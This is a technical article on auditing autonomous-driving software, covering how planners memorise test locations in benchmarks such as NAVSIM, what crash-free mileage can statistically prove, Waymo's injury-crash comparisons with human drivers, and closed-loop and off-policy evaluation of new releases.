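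The maps that two of the planners draw provide more direct evidence of memory. DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser predict the road layout around the car from current sensor data, and about 65% of that area is out of the sensors' view. Poh and colleagues measured accuracy as the area shared by the predicted and true roads, divided by the total area they cover together. DiffusionDrive's standard version scored 0.66 on visible road and 0.65 on road that no camera could see. It drew lane centre lines slightly better where they were out of view. The regional version scored 0.54 on visible road and 0.48 on hidden road. A network can predict some hidden road from the visible part, but it is unlikely to draw hidden lanes better than visible ones unless it has learned the place.

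Training a planner without map drawing doesn't remove this memory. When Poh and colleagues dropped the map training, the performance gap between visited and unvisited places barely changed for DiffusionDrive and grew from 3.5 to 5.8 points for Latent TransFuser. DrivoR, which was never trained to draw maps, also did better at visited places.

### The disagreement over Pittsburgh

Three months earlier, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) had instead concluded in *Driving on Memory* that memory of the test locations was unlikely to be the main explanation for DrivoR's high scores. When they removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data, its score on Pittsburgh scenes from NAVSIMv2, a newer version of the benchmark, rose from 39.0 to 42.7. When they held out two towns from Bench2Drive, a benchmark in a simulated world, the score went from 61.0 to 61.2.

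Poh and colleagues then removed Pittsburgh from the training data of DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser and tested both on recorded scenes. Each lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities, while Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. On the recorded scenes of NAVSIMv2, which are scored differently, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser lost about 19 and 16 points in Pittsburgh, respectively.

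Among other differences between the tests, NAVSIMv2 has a second stage, in which the planner starts from positions off the recorded path and receives artificial images of the scene from there. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), the benchmark multiplies the score on the recorded scene by a weighted average of the scores on the artificial ones. If a planner's first-stage score falls by a tenth and its second-stage score rises by a ninth, the product stays the same. Löwens and colleagues reported the combined score for this test, so a loss on the recorded scenes could have gone unnoticed.

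Memory may also be less useful in the second stage. A network may not recognise a street from an artificial image, or it may have learned the usual path there, which helps less when the car starts somewhere else. Both explanations are guesses, because Poh and colleagues did not run the second stage. They also left DrivoR out of their Pittsburgh test, so the opposing results come from different planners.

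Chance may also have contributed. Poh and colleagues trained Latent TransFuser three times with Pittsburgh and three times without it. The loss in Pittsburgh ranged from 5.4 to 14.8 points, depending on which two runs they compared. Given that variation, a rise of 3.7 points for DrivoR is weak evidence that memory doesn't matter. To settle the question, someone could train DrivoR several times with and without Pittsburgh and report the scores for the two stages separately.

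Löwens and colleagues' main experiment fits well with the finding that place memory raises scores. They replaced the DrivoR planner's camera images with stored information from other drives within 20 metres of the same spot, most of them weeks before or after the test drive. The planner could no longer see the current traffic, yet it scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored information. Knowing the road layout and the car's own motion is therefore enough for a high score. A planner can get the layout from camera images or from having trained there, and the regional division measures how much it depends on having trained there.

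Separating the training and test data by region does not make a four-second test require more attention to traffic. On Bench2Drive, where the routes are longer and the planner has to deal with other road users, the same replacement cut the score from 61.0 to 34.7. Even a high NAVSIM score on new streets gives an auditor little evidence that the car would react to a pedestrian.

### A procedure for the audit

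These studies suggest the following procedure for the invented service:

1. Obtain the position, direction, time and drive number of every recording that the company used for training, for tuning the software or for testing it. Calculate what share of the test scenes lies within a few metres of a training scene, and how many training scenes are later than the test.
2. Divide the city into regions and assign each region to training, tuning or testing. Each set needs a similar mix of junctions, roundabouts, fast roads and drop-off areas.
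3. Keep whole drives together. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that NAVSIMv1 has no standard set of scenes for choosing between models, so researchers who make one from the training data must separate it by drive and publish the list of scenes.
4. Train a second version of the software on the regional division, with the same settings. Compare it with the standard version on scenes that neither has trained on, and report places with and without an earlier training drive separately.
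5. Include a baseline that can't recognise a place. If it loses as much as the real system does, the cause is probably the mix of scenes.
6. Calculate the uncertainty over drives instead of scenes.

Dividing the city by region can conflict with keeping drives whole, because many drives cross a border. For nuScenes, Lilja and colleagues cut such drives at the border. To check the effect, they removed all test samples within 60 metres of a training sample. The appendix of their paper, *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, reports a negligible change in MapTRv2's score, from 26.2 to 25.8. Cutting a drive can still put the same van in both the training and test data. A fleet with millions of miles of driving has enough data to discard the drives that cross a border.

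Training the second version takes the most computation. Löwens and colleagues needed 56 hours on four graphics processors to train DrivoR for NAVSIMv2, and a commercial driving model would take far more. A check that needs less computation is to sort the existing test scenes by their distance from the nearest training drive and see whether the score falls as distance increases. The result is weaker evidence, because streets that the fleet rarely visits may also be harder to drive.

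The uncertainty calculation matters because scenes from the same drive resemble one another. If each drive supplies m scenes and the correlation between their scores is ρ, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent scenes by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

NAVSIMv1's 12,146 test scenes come from 136 drives, or about 89 per drive. If scores from the same drive had a correlation of 0.1, which is an assumed figure, the variance of the mean score would be 9.8 times what it would be if the scenes were independent. The test would then be about as informative as 1,240 independent scenes, and a confidence interval that ignored the grouping by drive would be about three times too narrow.

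Poh and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They drew whole drives at random, with replacement, until they had as many as in the original set, recalculated the difference between the two versions, and repeated this 2,000 times. DiffusionDrive lost 6.0 points, and the middle 95% of the bootstrap results ran from 4.7 to 7.6. This interval does not include the variation from retraining the same planner, so an auditor should also ask for several training runs. Poh and colleagues did three for DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser but only one for DrivoR.

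### When remembering a place is legitimate

A company whose cars will work only in City A could object that it is unfair to test them on streets absent from the training data, since human drivers also do better on roads they know. This is a good objection for City A's present streets, because a test that excludes all familiar places would underestimate how well the software drives there. The right test of that performance uses whole drives through City A from after the training period. This prevents leakage by time and by drive but allows familiar places.

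The objection doesn't hold when a street changes. In DiffusionDrive's results, for example, 5.4% of plans scored zero on mostly familiar streets and 10.6% on new ones. If 2% of City A's driving is on streets with a new layout, and software with these rates does as badly there as on new streets, the overall share is 0.98 × 5.4% + 0.02 × 10.6%, or 5.5%. The average rises by only 0.1 percentage points, so a company that watches only the average would miss that the failure rate on the changed streets had nearly doubled.

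Software could do worse on streets that have changed since it was trained than on new ones, because it would have learned the wrong layout. In one scene that Poh and colleagues examined, the regional versions predicted drivable road that was missing from the official map. The standard versions left it out, like the map, and the researchers took this as a sign that those versions reproduce what they learned about a place even where the cameras show otherwise. One scene is weak evidence, and the study did not test streets that had changed. An auditor could use the city's list of roadworks to find such streets, then test software trained before each change on recordings made after it.

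If local memory is useful, engineers can put it in a separate component. In *PriorEye*, Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini (2026) gave planners stored street-level images of the route up to about 100 metres ahead. With these images, the score of one planner, DrivoR, rose from 87.2 to 89.9 on recorded NAVSIMv2 scenes. The component adjusts how much weight the images get and has a fallback for when they are out of date or misaligned. An auditor can check the date of each image, replace the image or switch the whole component off, none of which is possible with a memory spread through a network's weights. However, Yeon and colleagues used the standard division of the data, so their result doesn't show how well the component works on streets where the planner never trained.

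The objection fails for City B, because on opening day the software has not yet been trained on that city's streets. Holding out regions of City A gives a useful preliminary test, but probably too easy a one. On Argoverse 2, MapTRv2 scored 65.3 with the standard split, 55.2 in new regions of familiar cities and an average of 45.5 in cities absent from its training data. *CityGen* (2026) therefore proposes a benchmark in which models are trained on all the Singapore scenes in nuScenes and tested on all the Boston ones.

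A car trained in one city can also be dangerous in another if it keeps driving the way it learned to. In one of the simulations by Wang and colleagues, two cars trained in Boston met on a Singapore street, drifted to their right as they would have in Boston, and collided head-on after 3.3 seconds. Adapting the software while it drives may only partly help. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* reports that this reduced the Boston-trained planner's collision rate from 0.45% to 0.25% in one Singapore district, but only from 0.51% to 0.47% in another.

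To support its claim about City B, the invented company therefore needs test recordings from that city that its engineers have not used for training or tuning. Human drivers can collect them before the service opens. If the company later retrains the software on some of City B's streets, test recordings from those streets can support a claim about how the software handles familiar places. To test how it handles new places, the company will need recordings from streets that were not used in training.

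## What a record of safe operation can prove

A service's driving record is the most direct evidence of how often it hurts people. How much that record can prove depends on how long it is, how rare the harm is, and whether the software and the streets stay the same.

### Miles without a failure

Suppose that failures occur at a constant rate of λ per mile and that each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

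e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

Any rate above the limit would produce such a record less than one time in twenty. The actual rate may be far lower, so the limit is not an estimate of it.

If the invented service drives its 50 million miles a year without a fatal crash, the upper limit is 6 per 100 million miles. For a single six-week release, with about 5.8 million miles, it is 52 per 100 million. American roads had an estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, a release from the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) put the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99. A clean year therefore can't rule out a service five times as deadly as ordinary American driving, and a clean release can't rule out one 47 times as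 deadly. (The comparison is approximate, because some fatal crashes kill several people.)

To bring the limit down to 1.10, the service would need 272 million miles without a fatal crash, which would take it almost five and a half years. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to 431 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) brought this argument into the debate about self-driving cars with *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They found that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. The fleets of the time would have needed tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far, so they concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate reliability before release.

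Small improvements take the most driving to prove. If the hypothetical service were 20% less deadly than the 2025 average, it would need about 6 billion miles to have an even chance of showing with 95% confidence that it is better at all. Driving that far would take it more than a century.

Fleet growth has made some of these waits much shorter. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average American driver. Waymo now drives 50 million miles a quarter, a rate at which it covers 272 million miles in about 16 months.

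It takes far fewer miles to show that more common harms are rare enough. The invented company wants to show that it has fewer than two injury crashes per million miles, and its true rate in City A is 1.54. It should expect about nine injury crashes during one software release. With nine crashes, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 2.7 per million miles, which is too high to support the claim. Over a full year, it should expect about 77 crashes, which would lower the limit to 1.9. The company can therefore support its claim for City A, but only by combining data from eight or nine versions of the software.

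### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the software and its surroundings stay fixed and that the miles are independent. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) notes that software updates and changing environments can break the assumptions of a constant rate and independence, though the models may still be useful approximations. The approximation can be poor for a fleet that keeps retraining on its own logs.

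Suppose that eight software releases each cause one fatal crash per 100 million miles and the ninth, now in use, causes six. The average over the nine is 1.6, about a quarter of the current release's rate. In its six weeks and 5.8 million miles, the ninth release can be expected to cause only 0.35 fatal crashes, so it has a 71% chance of causing none. A sixfold rise in injury crashes, from about nine to 53 in a release, would be hard to miss.

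One response is to fit a trend to the releases and extrapolate it, using what engineers call software reliability growth models. A trend fitted to eight good releases would not have predicted the bad ninth one. Zhao and colleagues warn that nobody can trust these models in advance, that they are especially problematic for highly reliable software, and that even a model that is usually accurate for a system can occasionally be badly wrong.

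**Surroundings.** The mix of driving conditions affects the crash rate even when the software stays the same. In City B, rainy nights raised the injury crash rate from 1.54 to 2.44 per million. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a car that moves between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is travelling faster than 15 metres a second, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. An accident can follow if the car overlooks the hazard or detects it late. The paper's example shows that safety can vary considerably between operating conditions, so a single rate for the whole domain may not be accurate for any of them.

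A company can also change the mix without meaning to. If it expands into quiet suburbs, its clean record grows quickly while its mileage in the busy centre hardly changes. An auditor should ask for the mileage in each of the conditions that matter most and calculate a separate limit for each. If rainy nights make up 6% of City A's miles, a clean year includes only 3 million rainy-night miles, and the limit for rainy nights is 100 per 100 million miles.

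One fault can affect a thousand robotaxis on the same day if they share software, so their failures are less independent than those of a thousand human drivers. Suppose a power cut turns off every traffic light in City A and the software handles dark junctions badly. That one cut could cause dozens of failures in an hour, yet fifty million miles driven without a power cut would provide almost no evidence about the fault. The relevant sample size for that fault is the number of power cuts in the record, which may be zero.

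### Adding what the assessor already believes

An assessor usually knows something about a system before it drives, from test results, the quality of the engineering and experience with similar systems. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the operating record. The assessor first expresses the knowledge as a prior, which gives the probabilities of different failure rates. The result depends on the prior, and few assessors could defend the whole prior.

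In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor needs to state only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, such as 90% confidence that the software meets its target. Many priors fit those beliefs. The assessor finds the one that gives the least support to the safety claim after the record is taken into account, and reports the resulting confidence.

For a clean record, the calculation is short. Let ε be the target rate, a the prior confidence that the software meets it, and b the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. The least favourable prior places probability a exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the target. It places the remaining 1 − a just above b, the unacceptable rate that best explains a clean record. After n clean miles, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than b is at least

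a·e^(−εn) / [a·e^(−εn) + (1 − a)·e^(−bn)].

Suppose the assessor of the invented service wants 95% confidence that the rate of fatal crashes is no higher than 1.10 per 100 million miles, and starts with 90% confidence that it is at most half that. One clean release raises the guaranteed confidence from 90% to 90.3%, and a clean year raises it to 92.2%. Reaching 95% takes 136 million miles, half what the simple formula requires. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 535 million miles, almost twice what the formula requires.

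Most of the confidence in the first case comes from the prior, so an audit has to examine where the 90% came from. If it came from a simulator that the company built from City A's logs, and the assessor then adds City A's miles, the assessor counts some of the evidence twice. The method makes conservative assumptions about anything the assessor leaves unstated, but it can't correct a stated belief that is too optimistic.

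A record of safe operation can also test the assumption that failures are independent. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) let an assessor have some doubt about independence and calculated the worst-case confidence after a growing number of decisions without failure. The confidence rose at first, but in every case with some doubt it later fell and eventually approached zero. This happens because an unreliable system can also have a very long run without failure if its failures come in clusters and conditions stay benign. Beyond some length, under the least favourable prior, lasting good conditions explain the run better than good software does. Evidence from different conditions might settle that doubt, but more miles of the same kind can't.

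### Carrying evidence from one release to the next

Salako and Muhammad say their results apply only between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment, unless an assessor extends the method. They cite several earlier studies that do this by using safe operation before a change as evidence of safety after it. This inference requires a justified belief about how the two versions are related, for example that the change was an improvement.

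Suppose that after the clean year the assessor is 92.2% confident that the old release meets the limit of 1.10 and, given everything known so far, 95% confident that the new release is no worse than the old one. The new release meets the limit if both beliefs are true. The chance that at least one is false is at most 7.8% + 5% = 12.8%. Before the new release has driven a mile, the assessor can therefore be at least 87.2% confident that it meets the limit.

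This is far more than could be shown from the new release's own six weeks of driving. But the doubts add up, and after eight updates with a 5% doubt about each, the guaranteed figure has fallen to 52.2%, not counting whatever the new miles add. A company that updates every six weeks therefore needs strong evidence for each comparison between releases, and the old miles alone can't provide it.

### Logs that record a failure without its type

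A crash log may record that the software failed but not how. Salako and Muhammad show that treating all such failures alike can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even with the most pessimistic prior.

The example is a safety monitor that approves or blocks each path the car plans. It can fail by blocking a safe path (a false positive) or approving a dangerous one (a false negative). The assessor starts with 90% confidence that these failures together occur at most about once in 9 billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a chosen upper bound. As long as the record shows no failures, it makes no difference whether the log would have recorded the type of any failure.

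After one failure, knowing its type greatly increases the number of further correct decisions an assessor needs to see. Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for the required confidence, and then fails once. Suppose also that the assessor can justify a tiny minimum rate for each of the two types of failure. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed then needs roughly 10 billion further correct decisions to regain that confidence, while one who knows the type needs about 10 trillion. If the assessor knows the type but can justify a minimum only for the two types combined, no number of correct decisions is enough.

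This happens because, under the least favourable prior, a monitor that meets its overall target may almost never approve a dangerous path, with needless interventions making up nearly all its failures. If the monitor being assessed then approves a dangerous path, its record is very hard to reconcile with such a monitor, and confidence that it is good falls sharply. When the log records only "failure", the assessor's model can't distinguish dangerous approvals from needless interventions, so the same event lowers confidence much less.

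Salako and Muhammad relate this to an earlier comparison by Peter Popov, in which a conservative analysis that ignored a car's operating modes was sometimes more optimistic than an ordinary analysis that included them. For logs that are already incomplete, they propose that the assessor calculate the confidence for every possible division of the failures into types and report the lowest. Two failures, for example, could be two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each.

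The numbers come from an invented example with extreme priors, and Salako and Muhammad do not suggest anyone should hold those priors. They also don't convert decisions into miles or crashes. The lesson is still useful, because recording the type of a failure when it happens takes much less effort than driving a thousand times further. But it isn't always easy. When a monitor makes the car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so engineers have to reconstruct it with a model that may be wrong.

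### Estimating what the fleet has not yet met

Failure rates concern events that have a name. An auditor also wants to know how often the cars will meet a kind of situation that is absent from the log. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives an answer from the log itself:

chance that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N,

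where N is the number of logged encounters and N₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once. If 150 of 10,000 encounters are of kinds seen only once, the chance is about 1.5%.

The reason is that an encounter picked at random from the 10,000 would have been new, had it come last, only if its kind appears nowhere else in the log. That is true of 150 of them, or 1.5%. If the order of the encounters doesn't matter, the next one should also have about a 1.5% chance of being new.

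In the invented service, this would mean that roughly 150 of the next 10,000 encounters are of kinds missing from the log, or slightly fewer as the log grows. If the software mishandles one in a hundred of those, it will fail one or two times per 10,000 encounters because of unfamiliar situations. The one-in-a-hundred figure needs separate evidence, because the Good–Turing estimate only measures how often unfamiliar situations occur.

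The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same. City A's 1.5% doesn't apply to City B, where trams are a hundred times as common, or to a new release that takes shorter gaps in traffic and so has different encounters. Clustered encounters can also distort the estimate. If a street festival puts forty cars in front of the same carnival float in one afternoon, that kind of encounter appears forty times and adds nothing to N₁, although the fleet has met it at only one event. Counting each event once, however many cars recorded it, reduces this error.

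The result also depends on how the engineers define a kind. If "cyclist" is one kind, hardly any encounter with a cyclist will be new. If they separate cyclists by speed, clothing, light and direction, almost every encounter may be unique, and the estimate approaches 100%. Both figures are valid, so a company could choose the definition that gives the answer it wants. An auditor should fix the list of kinds before seeing the counts, and make it fine enough to separate situations that call for different behaviour.

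Automatic labelling in the data loop also makes the estimate too low for the objects that the software fails to recognise. If the car's perception system labels the carnival float as a lorry, the log records another lorry instead of a new kind of object. People can check for this error by labelling a random sample of encounters from the raw video.

### What Waymo's miles show

The largest published record of driverless operation comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company counts the crashes it must report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. It compares them with police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also raises the human rate to allow for the 32% that NHTSA estimates go unreported to the police.

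The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made a separate comparison. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 977 incidents involving highly automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, and counted doubtful cases as reportable. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles.

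| Comparison | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–24 | Police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
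| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–24 | Injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

Both methods find that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they use different human benchmarks. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's human rate is 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo's figure is corrected for unreported crashes and reflects the dense streets where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues made no such correction and used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in Waymo's comparison and 76% fewer in Teoh and colleagues'. Removing the correction for unreported crashes from Waymo's overall comparison would reduce the difference from 82% to about 74%.

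Results for single cities can be much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin, although the Austin figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles. They also relied on Waymo for the mileage because no national rule requires companies to report it, and Waymo's competitors publish little or none.

Empty cars account for some of the difference in injuries, because they have no occupant to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. But this can't explain most of the result, because crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as injury crashes, and Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone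 is in the car.

There is less evidence on the most serious crashes. Based on Waymo's figures, its cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Even allowing for chance, Waymo's rate is no more than about 0.03 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.21. The count could rise, because Waymo leaves out cases until it has the police report.

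For deaths alone, the record does not yet settle whether Waymo is safer than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles, which gives the same upper limit as the invented service's clean year, 6 per 100 million. Human drivers in their comparison were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and a fleet that was no safer would have had a one-in-three chance of the same clean record. At that human rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have included about six fatal crashes. Its three serious crashes include any fatal ones, so it has probably had three or fewer fatal crashes. A fleet with the human rate would have a count that low about 15% of the time by chance. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

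This helps to resolve a public disagreement between Zipper's (2026) *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* and The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*. The Argument acknowledged that only Waymo's researchers had done some of the analyses, and the study by Teoh and colleagues has since filled part of that gap. The evidence now strongly favours The Argument's position for injury crashes on the streets Waymo has served, but Zipper's doubt is still reasonable for deaths.

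The comparison also depends on which human drivers are chosen. Teoh and colleagues note that the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, so beating it does not make a service "safe". A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's ride-hail drivers and put Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times theirs. The newsletter Changing Lanes objected that a single incident makes up a third of the report's case. If the figure rests on three crashes, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4. Professional drivers are a sensible standard for a taxi service, but three crashes are too few to show whether Waymo meets it.

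All these results combine many versions of Waymo's software. The company says that dividing the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics, and that it uses other methods to decide whether a new release is ready. Its cars now drive about 23 million miles in six weeks. At the current rate, they would have about 15 injury crashes over that distance, enough to detect a doubling of the rate. But six weeks without a fatal crash would only show that the fatal crash rate is at most 13 per 100 million miles. To lower that limit to 1.10 in the same time, Waymo would need a fleet about twelve times as large, which is one reason to give a new release to a few cars first.

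## Using old logs to judge new software, and adding trials where the logs are silent

A company wants to know how a new release will behave before any car runs it, but most of its evidence is logs from older releases. Those logs can mislead because a release that acts differently also gets into different situations. For example, a release that creeps further into junctions before it stops will block cycle lanes more often, and the old logs contain few examples of a car in that position.

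### How small errors build up

The best-known result on this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying recordings of an expert. If the program makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations that the expert reaches, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes when it acts on its own for T steps, because one mistake may lead to a situation that the expert never entered and the program never learned to handle. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates this result from earlier work by two of its authors.

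A program with a 0.1% error rate per step would make an average of 0.1 mistakes over 100 steps if its mistakes had no effect on later steps. If every step after the first mistake also went wrong, the average would be 4.9.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The program acts, the expert supplies the right action for each situation the program got into, and the engineers retrain the program on everything collected so far. If the expert can recover quickly from the program's mistakes, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task.

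Errors can grow faster when actions are continuous, as steering angles are. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the growth can be exponential in the number of steps, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. This worst-case result applies to programs that respond smoothly and predictably to their inputs. Expert data that vary enough around the usual path can prevent exponential growth, and programs that commit to several actions at a time did better in the experiments.

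How the software learned also matters. In *V-Max*, Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025) added small random disturbances to the car's first second in simulated driving scenes. Without them, a program trained by imitation completed 85% of scenes without colliding, leaving the road or running a red light. With them, it completed 35%. A program trained by trial and error in the simulator dropped only from 97% to 95%. The researchers had put less effort into tuning the imitation program, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it, but so large a fall would have been hard to predict from its undisturbed score.

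### Replaying a recording and letting the system drive

In an open-loop test, the software plans a response to a recording, but the recording continues as before. In a closed-loop test, the car moves as the software directs and its next input depends on where it has moved, so only this kind of test can show errors building up.

Closed-loop tests differ in how other road users behave. In Charraut and colleagues' main tests, other road users repeat their recorded movements. If the tested car drives more slowly than the recorded one did, the vehicle behind may run into it, although a real driver would have braked. Other tests let road users react. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) describes a Waymo simulator with vehicles that follow their logged paths and adjust only their speed, so they can brake for the tested car but can't steer around it.

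A driving model's score can depend heavily on the test. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 269 turns at junctions, using three simulators built from real recordings. Four of the models also had scores on NAVSIM, the benchmark of four-second plans, where between 86% and 95% of their plans for recorded turns succeeded under a strict rule. When these four drove the simulated turns themselves, they passed between 9% and 68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even under a more lenient rule. DrivoR, which had done well on NAVSIM, passed 13%, 38% and 54% in the three simulators. Replays of the recorded human drives passed at least 88% in each simulator.

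Gao and colleagues point out that NAVSIM contains only situations that the human driver reached, or ones close to them. They measured how often one model's planned path inside junctions left a 1-metre corridor around the human's path. This happened in 2–3% of frames when the model started from the recorded positions, and in 12% when it continued from positions it had reached itself.

Accumulated error is only part of the explanation, because cars also drift on straight roads and most of the models corrected that. Small errors in direction were harder to recover from at junctions. Turning the car by 4° at the junction entry made three models fail between 18% and 32% of the turns they otherwise passed, but only when the car pointed to one particular side. The researchers' own model passed 19% of turns in one simulator at first, 51% after training on logs and 76% after DAgger, which trains a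 model on its own mistakes.

A release that drives worse can even score better on an open-loop test. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated a planner on new logs in 12 training runs and compared each result with the version they treated as already deployed. The update did worse in closed-loop driving in all 12 runs, yet in six of them its planned paths were closer to the recorded ones. In one run, the distance error fell from 3.56 to 3.37 metres while the closed-loop score fell from 0.53 to 0.36. The main closed-loop test had only 64 scenarios.

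Open-loop scores that take account of safety are more informative than distance error. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results on NAVSIM with those on the interactive benchmark Bench2Drive. Distance error had no significant correlation with interactive driving across seven methods. The NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Bench2Drive results across eight methods, where 1 would mean an identical order. The method SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, which penalises its slow, cautious driving more heavily. A method can also rank well and still have a poor pass rate, as the failed turns show. An auditor can reasonably use open-loop scores to decide which releases to test further, but needs closed-loop results before accepting one.

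### Reweighting the old logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one version of a system would perform from data collected by another. A policy, in this sense, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The method gives each logged event an importance weight:

w = (how often the new version would be in this situation and take this action) / (how often the old version did).

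A logged event that would be five times as common under the new version counts five times. Engineers also weight events this way in simulators, where they can stage rare cases more often than they occur in operation.

The hypothetical robotaxi service has logs of 100,000 turns across oncoming traffic. The old release took a short gap in 10% of them, and the new one would take one in 50%.

| Gap | Logged turns | Logged failures | Old share | New share | Weight | Weighted failures |
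|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 90,000 | 9 | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 5 |
| Short | 10,000 | 10 | 10% | 50% | 5 | 50 |

The old release failed 19 times, but the weighted total is 55, nearly three times as many. This calculation assumes that a short-gap turn is equally risky whichever release makes it. If the new release also turns faster, the auditor has to treat fast and slow turns as different actions.

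The older approach multiplies the probability ratios of all the actions in a trip. If the new version is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 100 recorded actions, the trip's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or almost 14,000, so a few trips can dominate the estimate. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, avoid this by comparing how often the two versions visit each situation. In their example, two policies mostly move around a circle in opposite directions. Multiplying the ratios along each trip gives wildly varying weights, although both policies visit every point equally often. But the auditor has to estimate how often the new version visits each situation, because nobody has observed it.

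### Where the old version never went

Suppose instead that the old release took a short gap in only 0.1% of turns. The log then contains 100 such turns, each with a weight of 500. At the same risk per turn, there is about a 90% chance that none of the 100 failed, in which case the estimate for the new release would be about 5 failures per 100,000 turns, while the true figure is still 55. A single failure among the 100 would raise the estimate to about 505.

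If the old release never took a short gap, its logs contain no short-gap turns to reweight. The new release could fail on none of its short-gap turns or on all of them, so its overall failure rate could be anywhere from 5 to about 50,000 per 100,000 turns. Collecting ten times as many logs from the old release would give a more precise estimate of the risk of long gaps but leave this range almost unchanged.

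Such gaps are likely when software always picks the action it ranks highest. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, a 2026 paper on systems that rank items for users, explains that existing estimators fail badly in this case because they need some randomness in the old system's choices. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how a company can choose that randomness to make later evaluation reliable. A robotaxi could perhaps vary its choices among options that are about equally safe, but that wouldn't fill the risky gaps, where the auditor most needs data. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that off-policy evaluation can help to choose between policies but can't validate behaviour that the logged data don't support.

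### Choosing trials to fill the gaps

Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, propose combining the old logs with a limited number of trial runs in the places where the logs are thin. They measure the mismatch between the data and the new version's behaviour as

Ψ = Σ d(s,a)² / q(s,a).

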